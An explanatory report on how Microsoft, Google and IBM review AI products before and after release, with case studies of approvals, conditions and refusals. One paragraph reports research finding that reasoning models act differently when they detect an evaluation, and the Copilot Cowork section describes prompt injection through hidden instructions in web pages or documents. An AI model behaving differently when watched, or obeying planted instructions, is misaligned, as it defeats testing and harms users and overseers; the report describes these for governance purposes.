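The company seems to apply these criteria broadly. It reviewed the voice feature of its Copilot chatbot because voice and audio brought new risks. It also reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings, because of its "agentic capabilities," according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Such an agent does not obviously meet any of the three criteria, although it could do real damage by sending the wrong email. Applying the criteria broadly lets reviewers look at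 new technology before anyone has written a rule for it, but it also makes it harder for product teams to know in advance whether they need a review.

### How a sensitive case reaches a decision

Microsoft's training module for other organizations, *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, describes how the company handles a case. An employee reports it through a central tool, which sends it to the local Champ. The Champ gathers the facts with the Office of Responsible AI and looks for guidance from earlier cases. If there is none, or if the case needs more expertise, the Champ presents it to a working group of the Aether Committee, an internal body that advises Microsoft's senior leaders on AI. The committee can take up the case itself, and the senior leaders decide cases that are both novel and high-impact.

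The module's example is a law enforcement agency that wanted facial recognition for three purposes: checking drivers' identities at traffic stops, speeding up prison check-in, and verifying prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. The working group rejected the use at traffic stops because the technology was not mature enough and a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest. It agreed to a trial version for the two prison uses, provided that the agency kept people in control of the system, trained its staff, and came back to Microsoft before using the technology for anything else.

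Splitting up the request let the reviewers refuse the most dangerous part without turning down the whole project. Their distinction is reasonable, since a prison has a known population and more predictable conditions than a roadside. But prisoners have much less freedom to refuse a scan or complain about an error, so the lower technical risk does not settle the human rights question.

The 2025 report describes a somewhat different structure, in which a permanent Sensitive Uses team handles the cases and a Sensitive Uses Panel adds expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. The panel has probably taken over the working group's role.

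### Smart Impression, from submission to release

In its 2025 report, Microsoft follows one medical product, Smart Impression, through the whole process. Radiologists end their reports with an "impression," a summary of the important findings and recommendations that other doctors use to treat the patient. Smart Impression drafts this summary from the radiologist's findings. The product team had to submit it for a Sensitive Uses review because it used generative AI to support healthcare decisions.

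During the review, the team identified ungrounded content, meaning summaries that don't match the findings, as a key risk. A draft might mention something the radiologist never found, or leave out where in the body a problem was. For each release, the product team tracked these discrepancies with automated tests and evaluations by practicing radiologists.

The Sensitive Uses team then set requirements that went beyond the general rules. To meet them, the product team left the feature off by default, so radiologists have to choose to use it. The software displays a notice that the draft needs checking and adds the draft to a patient's record only after the radiologist has signed off. The product team also gave radiologists a way to report problems and documented the product's limits.

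Microsoft released the product in stages. In a private preview, more than 100 radiologists used it on 40,000 reports. The team interviewed radiologists in two rounds and visited three sites. The radiologists said that the drafts were acceptable for real work and saved time. The team improved the model before a wider public preview. By the end of that preview, radiologists accepted half of the drafts unchanged, and almost three quarters unchanged or with minor edits. Microsoft then made the product available across the United States.

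These acceptance figures are the only results Microsoft gives, and they are hard to interpret because a tired or trusting radiologist may accept a draft that is wrong. Microsoft knows about this danger, since its reviews of medical products often focus on how to stop users from relying on the products too much. The most important safeguard, the radiologist's signature, also works only if the radiologist reads the draft carefully. An error rate for the accepted drafts would have been much more informative.

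The product team also studied the accepted drafts while improving the model. If some contained errors that nobody caught, the team may have treated mistakes as good examples. Still, the review clearly shaped the product, because the reviewers' requirements correspond to features a radiologist can see on screen.

### Central oversight in 2026

Microsoft now runs two central checks before release, a general one for generative AI products and features and the Sensitive Uses review. Both have grown quickly. Product teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases in 2024 and nearly 2,500 between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day.

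In the same twelve months, the Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases. It has handled over 1,900 since 2019, so almost a quarter of its cases came in the latest year. More than 30% of the year's cases involved agents or similar forms of autonomy. Nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, and healthcare and life sciences accounted for about a fifth of those.

Microsoft has partly automated the sorting of generative AI cases to cope with their volume. An employee answers a few factual questions about a product, and software assigns a risk level and matching requirements. People without special training can use the system, and a team making a small change doesn't have to meet rules written for a powerful new model. But the answers come from people who want to launch, and a wrong one could give a risky product weaker requirements than it needs. Microsoft has added quality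 checks to catch such cases but hasn't reported how many they catch.

In different parts, the 2026 report describes the same 2,500 cases as submissions "to receive guidance," pre-release reviews, and releases that Microsoft assessed. A team that received guidance did not necessarily receive approval, and the report does not give the number of products that reviewers delayed or refused.

Microsoft also rebuilt the Responsible AI Standard in the year to mid-2026, with help from more than 80 employees on over 30 teams. The new version has separate categories for AI models, the platforms customers build on, and finished applications. Each category has core requirements that apply to everything in it, and scenario requirements that apply only in certain cases, such as agents, the most advanced models, or chatbots that hold long personal conversations. Microsoft can therefore change its rules for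 agents without revising the rest of the Standard.

Another new chapter covers AI applications that Microsoft buys from other companies and deploys for its employees or customers. Under this chapter, deployments that involve a restricted use "cannot proceed." Under the 2022 Standard, teams only had to follow the requirements for the particular restricted use.

### Continuous checks for AI agents

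A review before release works best when a product stays the same afterward, which is less likely with AI agents. An agent may combine several models, remember earlier conversations, and use tools that a customer connects months after launch. Its risks depend heavily on which files it can open and which actions it can take, and reviewers can't know all of that in advance. For these reasons, Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) describes a move toward "continuous, lifecycle-based" governance.

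Microsoft's researchers found that reasoning models behave differently when they detect an evaluation. The models were more likely to comply with a harmful request if it seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. A pre-release test that a model recognises could therefore make it seem more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. Other models might seem safer than they are, so reviewers need to see how the product behaves with real users.

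Microsoft already instructed teams in its 2022 Standard to monitor their products after launch and repeat many of their tests. With agents, however, some controls operate while the product is running. Microsoft gives each agent its own identity so that administrators can see what it did and block it if necessary. Rules that run alongside the agent determine which tools and data it may use, and sensitive or irreversible actions can wait for a person's approval.

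Copilot Cowork went through both kinds of check. Before release, the Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's red team identified its main risks. One was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The product team ran its own tests and reported "a higher degree of resistance" to these risks, but did not state the baseline. Cowork can access only the files and functions that its user can access. It asks before sending or changing anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. A limited group of customers got access in late March 2026, and general release followed in June.

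These controls shift some of the judgment from Microsoft's reviewers to its customers. An administrator has to set sensible permissions, and a user has to read each request before approving it. Someone who has approved forty harmless emails may not look closely at the next one. Because the controls make an exception for permission given in advance, a user who writes "reply to everyone who asks" approves the replies before anyone has seen them.

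Continuous checking also depends on good records. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Copilot to open files without this appearing in the audit log, which customers rely on to see who did what. Microsoft had captured the activity in a separate set of logs, which made it much easier to check whether anyone had harmed customers this way. It analyzed more than 90 million entries, found no evidence of such harm, and fixed the fault.

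Microsoft has kept its pre-release reviews and added continuous checks. This gives product teams more work, but the reviews can stop a bad idea before it reaches anyone, and the continuous checks can catch problems that nobody predicted, usually after some users have encountered them.

### IBM's AI Ethics Board

IBM gives the central role to a board. Its members are leaders from across the company with different professional backgrounds, according to IBM's *Balancing innovation and trust*. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, and Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, became its co-chairs in 2019. IBM now calls the board the IBM Responsible Technology Board.

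The board's authority appears to have grown. IBM's early plan was for a board that would "discuss, advise and guide (eventually govern)" the development and use of AI, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of a case study on the company. More recently, IBM has described the board as responsible for "governance and decision-making" and for assessing uses that raise ethical concerns.

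Leaders with departments to run can't examine every project, so IBM relies on "focal points," employees in each business unit who start reviews and make sure colleagues follow the rules. Microsoft's Champs have a similar role. According to IBM, reviewers consider who will use the system, whether it could cause harm, and whether it would violate anyone's rights. They check it against privacy law, industry regulations, and the company's principles of fairness, transparency, explainability, robustness and privacy. They also consult earlier decisions and a list of uses that need the board's approval.

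All IBM employees can see the results of the board's reviews, as IBM (2023) noted when it promoted a case study by the research firm Gartner. A salesperson can therefore check whether the board has rejected an idea before promising it to a customer, and employees can notice if the board treats two similar cases differently. However, reviewers probably write less frankly when so many colleagues can read their reasoning.

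IBM's public accounts are much less detailed than Microsoft's, and they are partly advertising. *A look into IBM’s AI ethics governance framework*, by Montgomery and Rossi, describes the company's approach and also recommends its governance software and consulting services. The accounts explain who is supposed to do what, but give much less evidence of how the board handles a difficult case.

### What each arrangement gains and costs

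| | Google, 2018–2023 | Microsoft, 2026 | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the body? | Specialists on the central team; senior executives on the ATRC | Specialists in the Office of Responsible AI and on an expert panel; vice presidents on the Responsible AI Council | Leaders from across the company |
| What triggers a review? | An employee's request or the central team's own search | A generative AI release, or any of the three Sensitive Uses criteria | A focal point, or a use on the board's list |
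| Is it compulsory? | Mostly voluntary at first; for all generative AI by 2023 | Yes, in both cases | Yes, for uses on the list |
| Who decides? | Reviewers; the ATRC in the hardest cases | Reviewers and the Office; senior leaders in novel, high-impact cases | The board |
| What does the company publish? | Principles, yearly reports, selected cases and approximate counts | The 2022 Standard, yearly reports, selected cases and approximate counts | General descriptions of the board and its criteria |

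A board of leaders, like IBM's, can commit the company's departments to a decision without further negotiation. Specialists have more time and expertise, but they may have to persuade an executive who has other priorities. Microsoft and Google both tried to combine these advantages by having specialists handle most cases and executives the hardest ones. In all three companies, somebody below the top level decides which cases the executives see. This is often a Champ at Microsoft or a focal point at IBM, who may find it awkward to report a colleague's project.

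Written triggers make it easier to tell when a team should have asked for a review and didn't, but some harms fit none of them. Stereotyped pictures of people, for example, do not deny anyone a service and cause no obvious injury. Microsoft addresses stereotyping through a fairness goal in the Standard that applies whether or not a use is sensitive, so a company that copied only the Sensitive Uses procedure would miss it. Google's open invitation to request a review could cover any kind of harm.

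Compulsory review covers products that a voluntary system would miss, but it produces many more cases. Microsoft receives ten every working day, too many for its experts to give each one the attention that Smart Impression received, so the company uses software to sort them. How well a compulsory system works then depends on whether the sorting sends the right cases to people with enough time to review them.

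Under Microsoft's 2022 Standard, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed when a sensitive use needs stricter quality controls than the system's ordinary uses and the system can't meet them. When other systems miss certain release criteria, the team and its reviewers agree on a plan to manage the shortfall until they can fix it. This keeps minor problems from blocking a product, but a team that misses its own target may still be able to proceed.

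Microsoft's published rulebook shows outsiders what the company expects of its product teams, which Google's one-page summary does not. Google's accounts of individual cases, such as its text-to-speech reviews, sometimes reveal more about the reviewers' reasoning, including what they decided to withhold. The product reviews that Microsoft describes at length in its 2025 and 2026 reports all ended in a release. The company's example of a refusal, which involves police traffic stops, appears only in the training module.

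## Which other departments does the team depend on?

An AI assurance team depends on other departments to tell it about projects and to act on its advice. Engineers run many of the tests, lawyers work out what the law requires, salespeople know what the customer plans to do, and executives control the release. Few of these people report to the same manager as the reviewers, so much of their cooperation depends on company rules, habit or goodwill.

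### Early notice from product teams

Reviewers need to hear about a product while it is still easy to change, usually before anyone has collected data or trained a model. Google offered office hours at that stage, but attendance was optional. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes a stricter arrangement in the company's IT department. Engineers register each new AI system in an internal portal during the design phase and name the Champ who should review it, well before the longer pre-release assessment.

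Reviewers can help engineers in return by telling them early what the company will accept. Monika Gupta, a manager in that department, recalled that engineers were unsure at first how to use AI responsibly, so "the default was to restrain their own momentum." The article quoting her promotes Microsoft's approach, but clear rules plausibly do make cautious engineers faster. Late notice has the opposite effect. A reviewer who discovers a month before launch that the training data leaves out older people has to choose between delaying the product and settling for a warning in the documentation.

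Google's reviewers could also offer product teams ProFair (proactive fairness) tests. Google profiled three of the testers, a program manager and two analysts, who tested products before launch and taught other employees to do the same. They used focus groups and adversarial tests, in which testers try to provoke a bad result. Teams from Cloud, Image Search and YouTube asked for their help.

Google reported in 2021 that one ProFair consultation lasted nine months. Researchers were building a dataset for recognizing physical landmarks, and the testers helped them develop criteria for which types of landmark to include and how much training data each type needed. Few projects are likely to have received that much attention. The number of consultations doubled in the year to mid-2022, which probably explains why the testers spent so much time training others.

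### Measures from researchers

Before a reviewer can check whether a camera feature works equally well on all skin tones, somebody has to decide how to group the tones. The usual industry standard was the Fitzpatrick scale, which a dermatologist developed in 1975 to assess how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. Its six tones skew light, so a product could do well on the scale and still work poorly for many people with dark skin.

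Google's researchers worked with Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, who developed a scale of ten skin tones. Google reported that participants in a US study found it more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick scale and as representative as a cosmetics company's 40-shade palette. Forty shades would have been less practical because the people who label images struggle to tell such similar tones apart. Google began using the scale in its Pixel 7 phone, Photos and Image Search.

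Without a measure like this, a reviewer can object to a product but can't set a test for it to pass. The researchers also benefit, because they learn from reviews which problems arise in real products. The collaboration can still fail when researchers choose problems that are interesting to publish but reviewers need an answer within days.

### Turning law into engineering work

Lawyers tell reviewers what each country requires, and reviewers can warn lawyers about products that may soon fall under a new law. In 2023 Google was using a single process to check early designs against existing law, proposed legislation, technical standards and its AI Principles. When Microsoft rebuilt its Responsible AI Standard, its staff analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The company also treats its Sensitive Uses reviews as an early sign that a product may count as high-risk under the law, according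 to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*.

If the team's tie to the legal department is weak, reviewers may approve a product that is illegal in one of its markets. But even good legal advice can fail if engineers don't know what to do with it. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied this problem inside an AI startup with about ten people in development and related roles. Jarvers was the startup's AI governance officer, so he was studying his own work, while Papakyriakopoulos had no connection to the company.

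In November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner met for 90 minutes to work out how to meet 14 requirements for developers taken from the European Union's AI Act. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did and suggested further steps. The whole group then placed the suggestions on a chart by effort and impact.

The developers welcomed rules that required things they already wanted. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and the developers wanted logs to trace errors customers had reported. They also found that they were already meeting some rules without knowing it. The product was already designed to tell users that they were dealing with AI, for instance. But they saw almost no value in the Act's requirements for technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought mainly served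 auditors, and they rated both as high effort and low impact.

An assurance team depends heavily on those records. Developers who think a form exists for someone else's benefit will probably fill it out quickly and badly, and the reviewer then judges the product from an inaccurate description. After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil," but seven of the eight agreed that it competes with product improvements for time and resources.

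The study is limited because it covers one company, whose products the Act did not classify as high-risk, and because the participants gave their opinions to a colleague. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos also followed the results for only eight weeks. Their evidence is stronger on why developers resist some rules than on whether a workshop has a lasting effect on their behavior.

### Privacy and security

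Privacy staff can be an assurance team's best allies, because the launch process often already requires their involvement. But their goals sometimes conflict with the reviewers'. For example, a tester can't check whether a product works worse for women without knowing which users are women. Google asked in 2020 how it could collect as little personal data as possible while making sure that products were fair to different groups.

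A Google research team wanted to label people in a set of images by perceived gender and age range so that others could test vision software for bias. The labels were sensitive but necessary for the tests. Reviewers let the project go ahead with a data card explaining its limitations, and the team released labels for 100,000 images. Google's researchers also developed federated analytics, a way to learn how a model performs for different users without gathering their individual data in one place. It allows some fairness tests, but not all.

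The team depends on security staff to test products by attacking them. They might try prompt injection on an AI agent, for example, and reviewers can tell them which successful attack would hurt people most. Under Google's *AI Principles review process*, reviewers consult privacy and security experts "as needed," so this works only if reviewers recognize when they need that help.

Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry*, found that some employees had used the privacy department's authority for another purpose. The researchers interviewed 17 people who had worked on AI fairness, for about an hour each, then held five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers, engineers and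 product managers.

One data scientist's team proposed a fairness checklist several times, and the company rejected it each time. The company's privacy team already had a ten-question form that every product team had to complete before launching an AI product. The data scientist's team added its fairness questions to that form. Nobody had to persuade product teams to answer them, and people elsewhere in the company began asking how they could help.

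Deng and colleagues call this tactic "piggybacking." The data scientist doubted that it could last without more resources from senior leaders. Everyone who described piggybacking on privacy procedures worked at a company with at least 25,000 employees, and a small company may have no such form to use. Product teams may also start to treat fairness as part of privacy, even though a product can protect all its users' data and still work badly for many of them.

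### Human rights specialists and staff volunteers

Reviewers in California may not know how a police force in another country would use a product, or which groups that force already mistreats. Google had an internal human rights team for such questions and also consulted outsiders, including Business for Social Responsibility. This work included human rights impact assessments, which examine whose rights a technology could affect and how. Microsoft commissioned one on AI in 2018 and another on generative AI in 2024.

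Google commissioned its assessments only "as appropriate," and a study of a whole technology is too general to decide most launches. Consultants can give much more useful advice if reviewers bring them a specific product and customer while engineers can still change the product.

Google relied on its own staff for knowledge of everyday life in other places. Its *AI Governance reviews and operations* lists employee resource groups, networks of employees with a shared background or identity, as a source of cultural context. The ethics fellowship, whose members wrote fictional cases for reviewers, began with these groups. In the fellowship's first year, 191 people applied for 27 places.

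Google also recruited volunteers called Principles Pioneers, especially people whose viewpoints were underrepresented in the technology industry. They looked for unfairness and human rights problems in AI products and supplemented the ProFair testers' work. Their number rose from 75 in a pilot in late 2021 to 423 in 98 offices a year later. With a manager's approval, they could spend up to a fifth of their working hours on the program. If all of them had used the full allowance, they would have done the work of about 85 full-time employees. The real figure was probably much lower, since managers with deadlines have good reason to limit the time their staff spend on other work.

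By 2023 Google was using feedback from more than 1,000 employees, who represented 39 countries and regions and spoke over 85 languages. It passed their feedback to engineers who were automating its adversarial tests. These volunteers can catch an insult that a filter designed by English speakers would miss. But they all work for a large technology company, and may have little in common with a farmer or a prisoner who speaks the same language.

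### Trust and safety, sales and support

Trust and safety staff know how people abuse products because they deal with it every day. Reviewers need this experience before launch to judge which misuse is likely, and monitoring afterward to find out whether they were right. In return, reviewers can warn trust and safety staff about new kinds of abuse before the first reports arrive. If the two groups don't talk, reviewers may approve a product on the condition that nobody uses it for harassment, while no one is checking for harassment. Trust and safety has become more prominent in Google's public account of this work. Its vice president, Laurie Richardson, and Google DeepMind's head of responsibility introduced the company's 2026 report in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026).

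Salespeople often know who the customer will be, which is information that a product review lacks. Google made training in its AI Principles compulsory for Cloud employees who dealt with customers. At Microsoft, the employees who build custom systems for customers submit those projects for Sensitive Uses review, and reviewers might never have heard of many of them otherwise. Sales staff also benefit from an early answer, because a refusal is much less embarrassing before they have promised the customer anything. The weakness of relying on them is that they usually gain from closing a deal and not from reporting a doubt about it.

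Customer support staff hear about harms that everyone else missed. If they treat a complaint as an ordinary fault and close it with a refund, the reviewers don't learn about the harm and may approve the same mistake again. Microsoft has written procedures for 13 types of AI incident that involve several departments. Its security response center processed more than 11,000 reports in 2025, and the company says it uses what it learns from them to improve its policies and safeguards. Reviewers can tell support staff which complaints to look out for.

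### Risk managers, executives and the board

The enterprise risk management department tracks everything that could seriously damage a company, from fraud to fires. It can give an assurance team shared records, established procedures and a place in reports that executives already read. Reviewers give the department early warning of AI problems that might become expensive. In 2023 Google was moving its AI reviews into enterprise risk management, partly to cope with the growing number of reviews and partly to prepare for new laws.

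A drawback of this arrangement is that risk managers mainly consider what could hurt the company, while Google's AI Principles address what could hurt people. The two overlap when victims can sue or attract journalists' attention. When victims can do neither, a serious harm may look like a small risk, and reviewers have to insist on counting it.

Reviewers lack the authority to move a launch date, pay for another round of tests, or settle a disagreement between two departments, so they depend on executives to do it. Executives need to understand the issues to make these decisions well, and in 2022 Google put 16 executives from ten product areas through a version of its ethics fellowship. Microsoft's Responsible AI Council includes vice presidents from engineering, sales, and business functions, so its decisions can bind the people who sell a product as well as those who build it.

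The board can question executives who overrule their reviewers if it hears about the disagreement. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders report to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. Google's AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet board members, makes recommendations about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), other groups review individual launches, and a forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of new models. Board members on the council may therefore discuss the distant future of AI in detail but hear little about products that are about to launch.

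### The people who translate

Even when every department is willing to help, someone has to explain each one's perspective to the others. Deng and colleagues found that engineers tended to judge a model by its output, while designers and product managers thought about how customers would experience it. The two groups could discuss "fairness" without noticing that they meant different things by it.

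Interviewees tried many ways to close this gap. One product manager turned regular staff meetings into evaluations, where engineers and product staff went through the model's false alarms and missed cases together. The same manager rated products from 1 to 10 because, as the manager put it, "Engineers, they just don't like low scores." Other interviewees admitted that scores left out much of what mattered about fairness, but used them because engineers paid attention to numbers.

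A machine learning engineer at a small consulting company kept getting the same questions from colleagues and wrote a free crash course on AI fairness in her spare time. The company then made it standard material for new employees. It sometimes needed several major revisions in a week to stay current, and her managers usually overlooked the effort. Most of the companies in the study did not count fairness work in annual evaluations. A designer who scheduled a second workshop had to answer a data scientist who thought the first one had settled the matter.

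Work like this is fragile as well as unfair to the people who do it. If the connection between two departments depends on one employee's work in the evenings, it can disappear when that employee changes jobs. Deng and colleagues suggest including this work in performance goals, although they recognize it is hard to measure. Everyone in their study had chosen to work on fairness, so the findings describe committed employees better than typical ones. Of the 23 participants, 15 lived in the United States.

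### Central reviewers, embedded reviewers, or both

A company can keep its reviewers in one central team, place them inside product groups, or combine the two. Central reviewers see cases from across the company, which helps them treat similar products alike. The head of a product group also doesn't decide their pay. But they may hear about projects late and have to learn each product from the beginning. Embedded reviewers can attend planning meetings and know whom to ask about the data, but the managers who want a launch may also decide their promotions.

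Google and Microsoft both chose to combine local and central review. At Google, reviews in individual product areas gathered detailed information that central reviewers could use. At Microsoft, Champs handle everyday questions, and central experts in responsible AI, security and privacy join the assessment when a project involves generative AI or a sensitive use. This gives reviewers early notice and some distance from the product, but it also means more meetings and a greater risk that each reviewer will assume another has checked something.

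Neither company has published figures comparing how many problems central and embedded reviewers catch, so the case for a mix rests on reasoning. The case seems strongest for large companies, especially if the central office has a say in the embedded reviewers' careers. The startup in *Engaged AI Governance* had one governance officer, so it hardly faced the choice between central and embedded reviewers.

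### An invented product, from idea to release

Suppose a company is building a phone assistant for landlords. Tenants call to report a repair, and the assistant decides how urgent it is. **The product, the dates and all the numbers here are invented.**

| Time | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months before release | Product team | Registers the idea and meets a reviewer |
| 8 months | Sales | Asks the first customers how they will use the call records |
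| 8 months | Legal and human rights staff | Check housing and AI law, and ask what happens to a tenant whose emergency the assistant misses |
| 7 months | Privacy | Agrees on how to record test calls and ask callers for their first language |
| 5 months | Research and engineering | Test the assistant with callers of different ages and accents |
| 3 months | Security and trust and safety | Try to steal records and flood the line with fake emergencies |
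| 1 month | Risk managers and executives | Record the remaining risks and decide on release |
| After release | Customer support | Sends every missed emergency to the reviewers |

Sales learns that one landlord wants to search the records for tenants who complain often. Eight months before release, engineers can leave out the search function and lawyers can forbid this use in the contract, but a month before release, the landlord may already have paid for the function.

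The tests then show that the assistant misses 2% of emergencies reported by native speakers and 7% of those reported by everyone else. If native speakers make four fifths of the calls, the overall rate is 3%, which might look acceptable. The engineers can see the difference only because privacy staff agreed two months earlier to let them ask about first languages.

The reviewers recommend sending every call that mentions gas, fire or flooding to a person. Landlords would then have to staff the line at night, so sales would have to renegotiate its contracts, and an executive would have to accept that some customers will leave. The new contracts would also have to require landlords to pass complaints on to the company's support staff, because a tenant with an unrepaired gas leak will call the landlord and support won't otherwise hear about it.

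## What have reviews stopped, changed or missed?

Google and Microsoft each review hundreds of AI cases a year, but outsiders know of only a handful that reviewers turned down. Much of the record comes from Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control*, a September 2021 article based on interviews with the AI ethics chiefs of Google, Microsoft and IBM. The chiefs knew the cases well but had an interest in showing that their committees could refuse profitable work. Journalists have reported later cases from leaked records and a former employee's complaint, usually with less detail about the reasoning.

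### Facial recognition at Google

In December 2018 Google announced that its cloud business would not sell general-purpose facial recognition APIs (application programming interfaces) until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions." These APIs would have let customers' software use a service run by Google to match faces for almost any purpose. Google wanted to avoid "abuse and harmful outcomes" but did not tie the decision to a specific AI principle. The closest is probably its pledge against surveillance that violates international norms. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, had not specified which questions needed answers or whether police and military customers could ever buy the technology.

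Google explained in 2021 that Cloud's own product reviewers proposed the limit and the ATRC affirmed it. Backing a limit suggested by part of the business is easier for executives than overruling a division that wants to launch. Still, customers in several industries had asked for the technology, so the decision probably cost Google some sales.

The refusal was also limited, because Google kept using facial recognition in its own products. The Nest Hub Max, a smart home display, has a feature called Face Match that recognizes household members. Google kept it off by default, tested it for gender and skin tone bias, and designed it to match faces on the device without sending video to the company.

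Google later developed a much smaller cloud product, a Celebrity Recognition API, for media companies that wanted to search their archives for famous faces. Business for Social Responsibility warned that customers could repurpose it for surveillance. On its advice, Google limited access to vetted customers, defined "celebrity" narrowly, and restricted the tool to professionally produced content. Customers cannot add faces, and celebrities can opt out. The ATRC approved the product before its release.

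The rule against adding faces is the strongest of these safeguards, because a customer who wants to track a private person cannot add that person's face. The opt-out is weaker, since it works only for celebrities who know the tool exists.

### The credit-scoring deals

In September 2020, Google Cloud considered helping a financial company decide whom to lend money to. The client thought AI could judge creditworthiness better than other methods, and Google expected the market for such systems to be worth billions of dollars a year. Frey, who sat on both of Cloud's ethics committees, told Reuters that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the deal in October.

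The relevant principle was the one on unfair bias. The committee, known inside Google as Lemonaid, reasoned that the system would have to learn from past data and could repeat discrimination against people of color and other marginalized groups. It then barred all financial deals related to creditworthiness until the company could resolve these concerns.

According to Google, this policy came at the end of a longer process. Cloud's product committee decided against a creditworthiness product in 2019 and confirmed that decision in mid-2020. During 2020, the deal committee considered several custom projects and decided not to pursue "many of these." That wording leaves open whether it accepted some before the policy took effect. The earlier product decisions evidently didn't keep similar deals from reaching the deal committee, which may be why it wanted a general rule.

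The two accounts differ on who decided. Google's 2021 report describes a deal committee of four senior executives who must all agree, not a group of about 20. But Google's 2020 report describes a body with "a clear quorum structure," meaning a minimum number of members who must take part. Such a rule would be pointless if all four members had to agree every time, so the committee may have changed after the vote. Alternatively, about 20 people may have discussed the deal while only four had the formal power to decide.

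The committee's worry was reasonable, since a model trained on biased lending decisions will tend to copy them. But the client still had to decide whom to lend to, presumably with older methods that could be biased too. Google's later practice of weighing the harm of not launching would have required comparing the model with those methods, and neither account includes such a comparison. The committee treated the refusal as temporary, telling the sales team that Cloud hoped to develop credit-related products someday, once research on preventing bias had advanced enough.

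Legal uncertainty may also have played a part. Bill Foster, a US congressman who had held hearings on algorithms in financial services, told Reuters that technology companies might stay out of very sensitive areas until the rules were clear.

### Emotion reading and fever cameras

In 2020 the ATRC, a council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, decided to hold back new Google services that read people's emotions. Gennai told Reuters that one reason was that people in different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings, so software that guesses at emotions could be insensitive.

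Reuters did not report which AI principle the council applied. The principle on unfair bias fits, because the software would probably misread some groups more often than others. The principle on scientific excellence also fits, because a smile is weak evidence of happiness in any culture.

The decision covered new services, but Google had offered one since 2015 that sorted photos of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise. Cloud's second ethics committee, known as Iced Tea, placed it under review in 2021, several months after the council had decided that newer services should wait. Launch reviews don't cover products released before the reviews began, so someone has to go back and look for them.

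Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition technology to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, which then consisted of about 20 department leaders, declined, in what became the company's best-known refusal. Montgomery told Reuters that the board thought manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

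The principle at stake was privacy, and the board's reasoning resembles the necessity condition in Google's surveillance framework, since a less intrusive method was available. Manual checks, however, required an employee to stand near people who might be infectious. IBM later discontinued its face-recognition service, so it probably lost little in the long run by refusing.

### The drone-swarm contest

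In early 2026 Google entered a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice controls for swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but on February 11 the company told the government it was dropping out, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Records seen by Bloomberg indicate that the decision followed an internal ethics review and that Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing."

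A Google spokesperson gave a similar explanation in public, saying the company had "decided not to pursue a bid" so that it could focus on work where its models were most effective, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, a reprint of Bloomberg's longer text. That wording is odd because Google had already submitted a proposal and advanced in the contest. The spokesperson did not address questions about an ethics review.

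The contest raised the question of weapons directly. A commander would say a word such as "left," and software would turn it into instructions for the drones. Later stages called for sharing information about targets and "launch to termination." SlashGear's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* quoted the Pentagon's statement that the technology would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of such systems.

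Under Google's 2018 principles, reviewers would have had strong grounds to refuse. But the company had removed its weapons pledge a year before the exit, so it is unclear which standard they applied. In April 2026 the spokesperson said Google still opposed autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight." A voice-controlled swarm starts with a human order, but reviewers could disagree about whether that is enough oversight.

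The records show that the review preceded the exit, but Bloomberg did not report what the reviewers concluded or who made the final decision. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* described the contest as a weapons application that the review "could not approve," but it cited no evidence of a verdict beyond Bloomberg's reporting. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* also relied on Bloomberg, so the additional coverage does not strengthen the evidence.

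Several employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed, which suggests that the decision came from outside their team. Hundreds of employees urged Pichai in a letter to refuse classified military work, but they sent it in late April, too late to have caused the decision.

The contest continued after Google left. The Pentagon had also picked OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. Anthropic applied after concluding that its proposal did not cross its red lines on autonomous weapons, but it was not selected. If Google's reviewers did object, Google and Anthropic, which both had stated limits on autonomous weapons, reached opposite conclusions about the same contest.

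### Products released with conditions

Microsoft's reviewers spent more than two years debating Custom Neural Voice, software that can reproduce a voice from a short sample. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that the Sensitive Uses panel included specialists in human rights, data science and engineering. They weighed the benefit to people with impaired speech against risks such as political deepfakes, and consulted Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The panel approved a full release in February 2021 on two main conditions. Microsoft must verify the consent of anyone whose voice a customer wants to copy, and a team with trained Responsible AI Champs must approve each purchase.

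The case involves several of Microsoft's principles, including privacy for the speaker and transparency for the listener. The consent rule protects the speaker much more than the listener. A fraudster could hire a willing actor, copy the actor's voice, and use it to pose as a bank employee. Only the purchase check could stop this, and it depends on someone noticing that the customer is dishonest.

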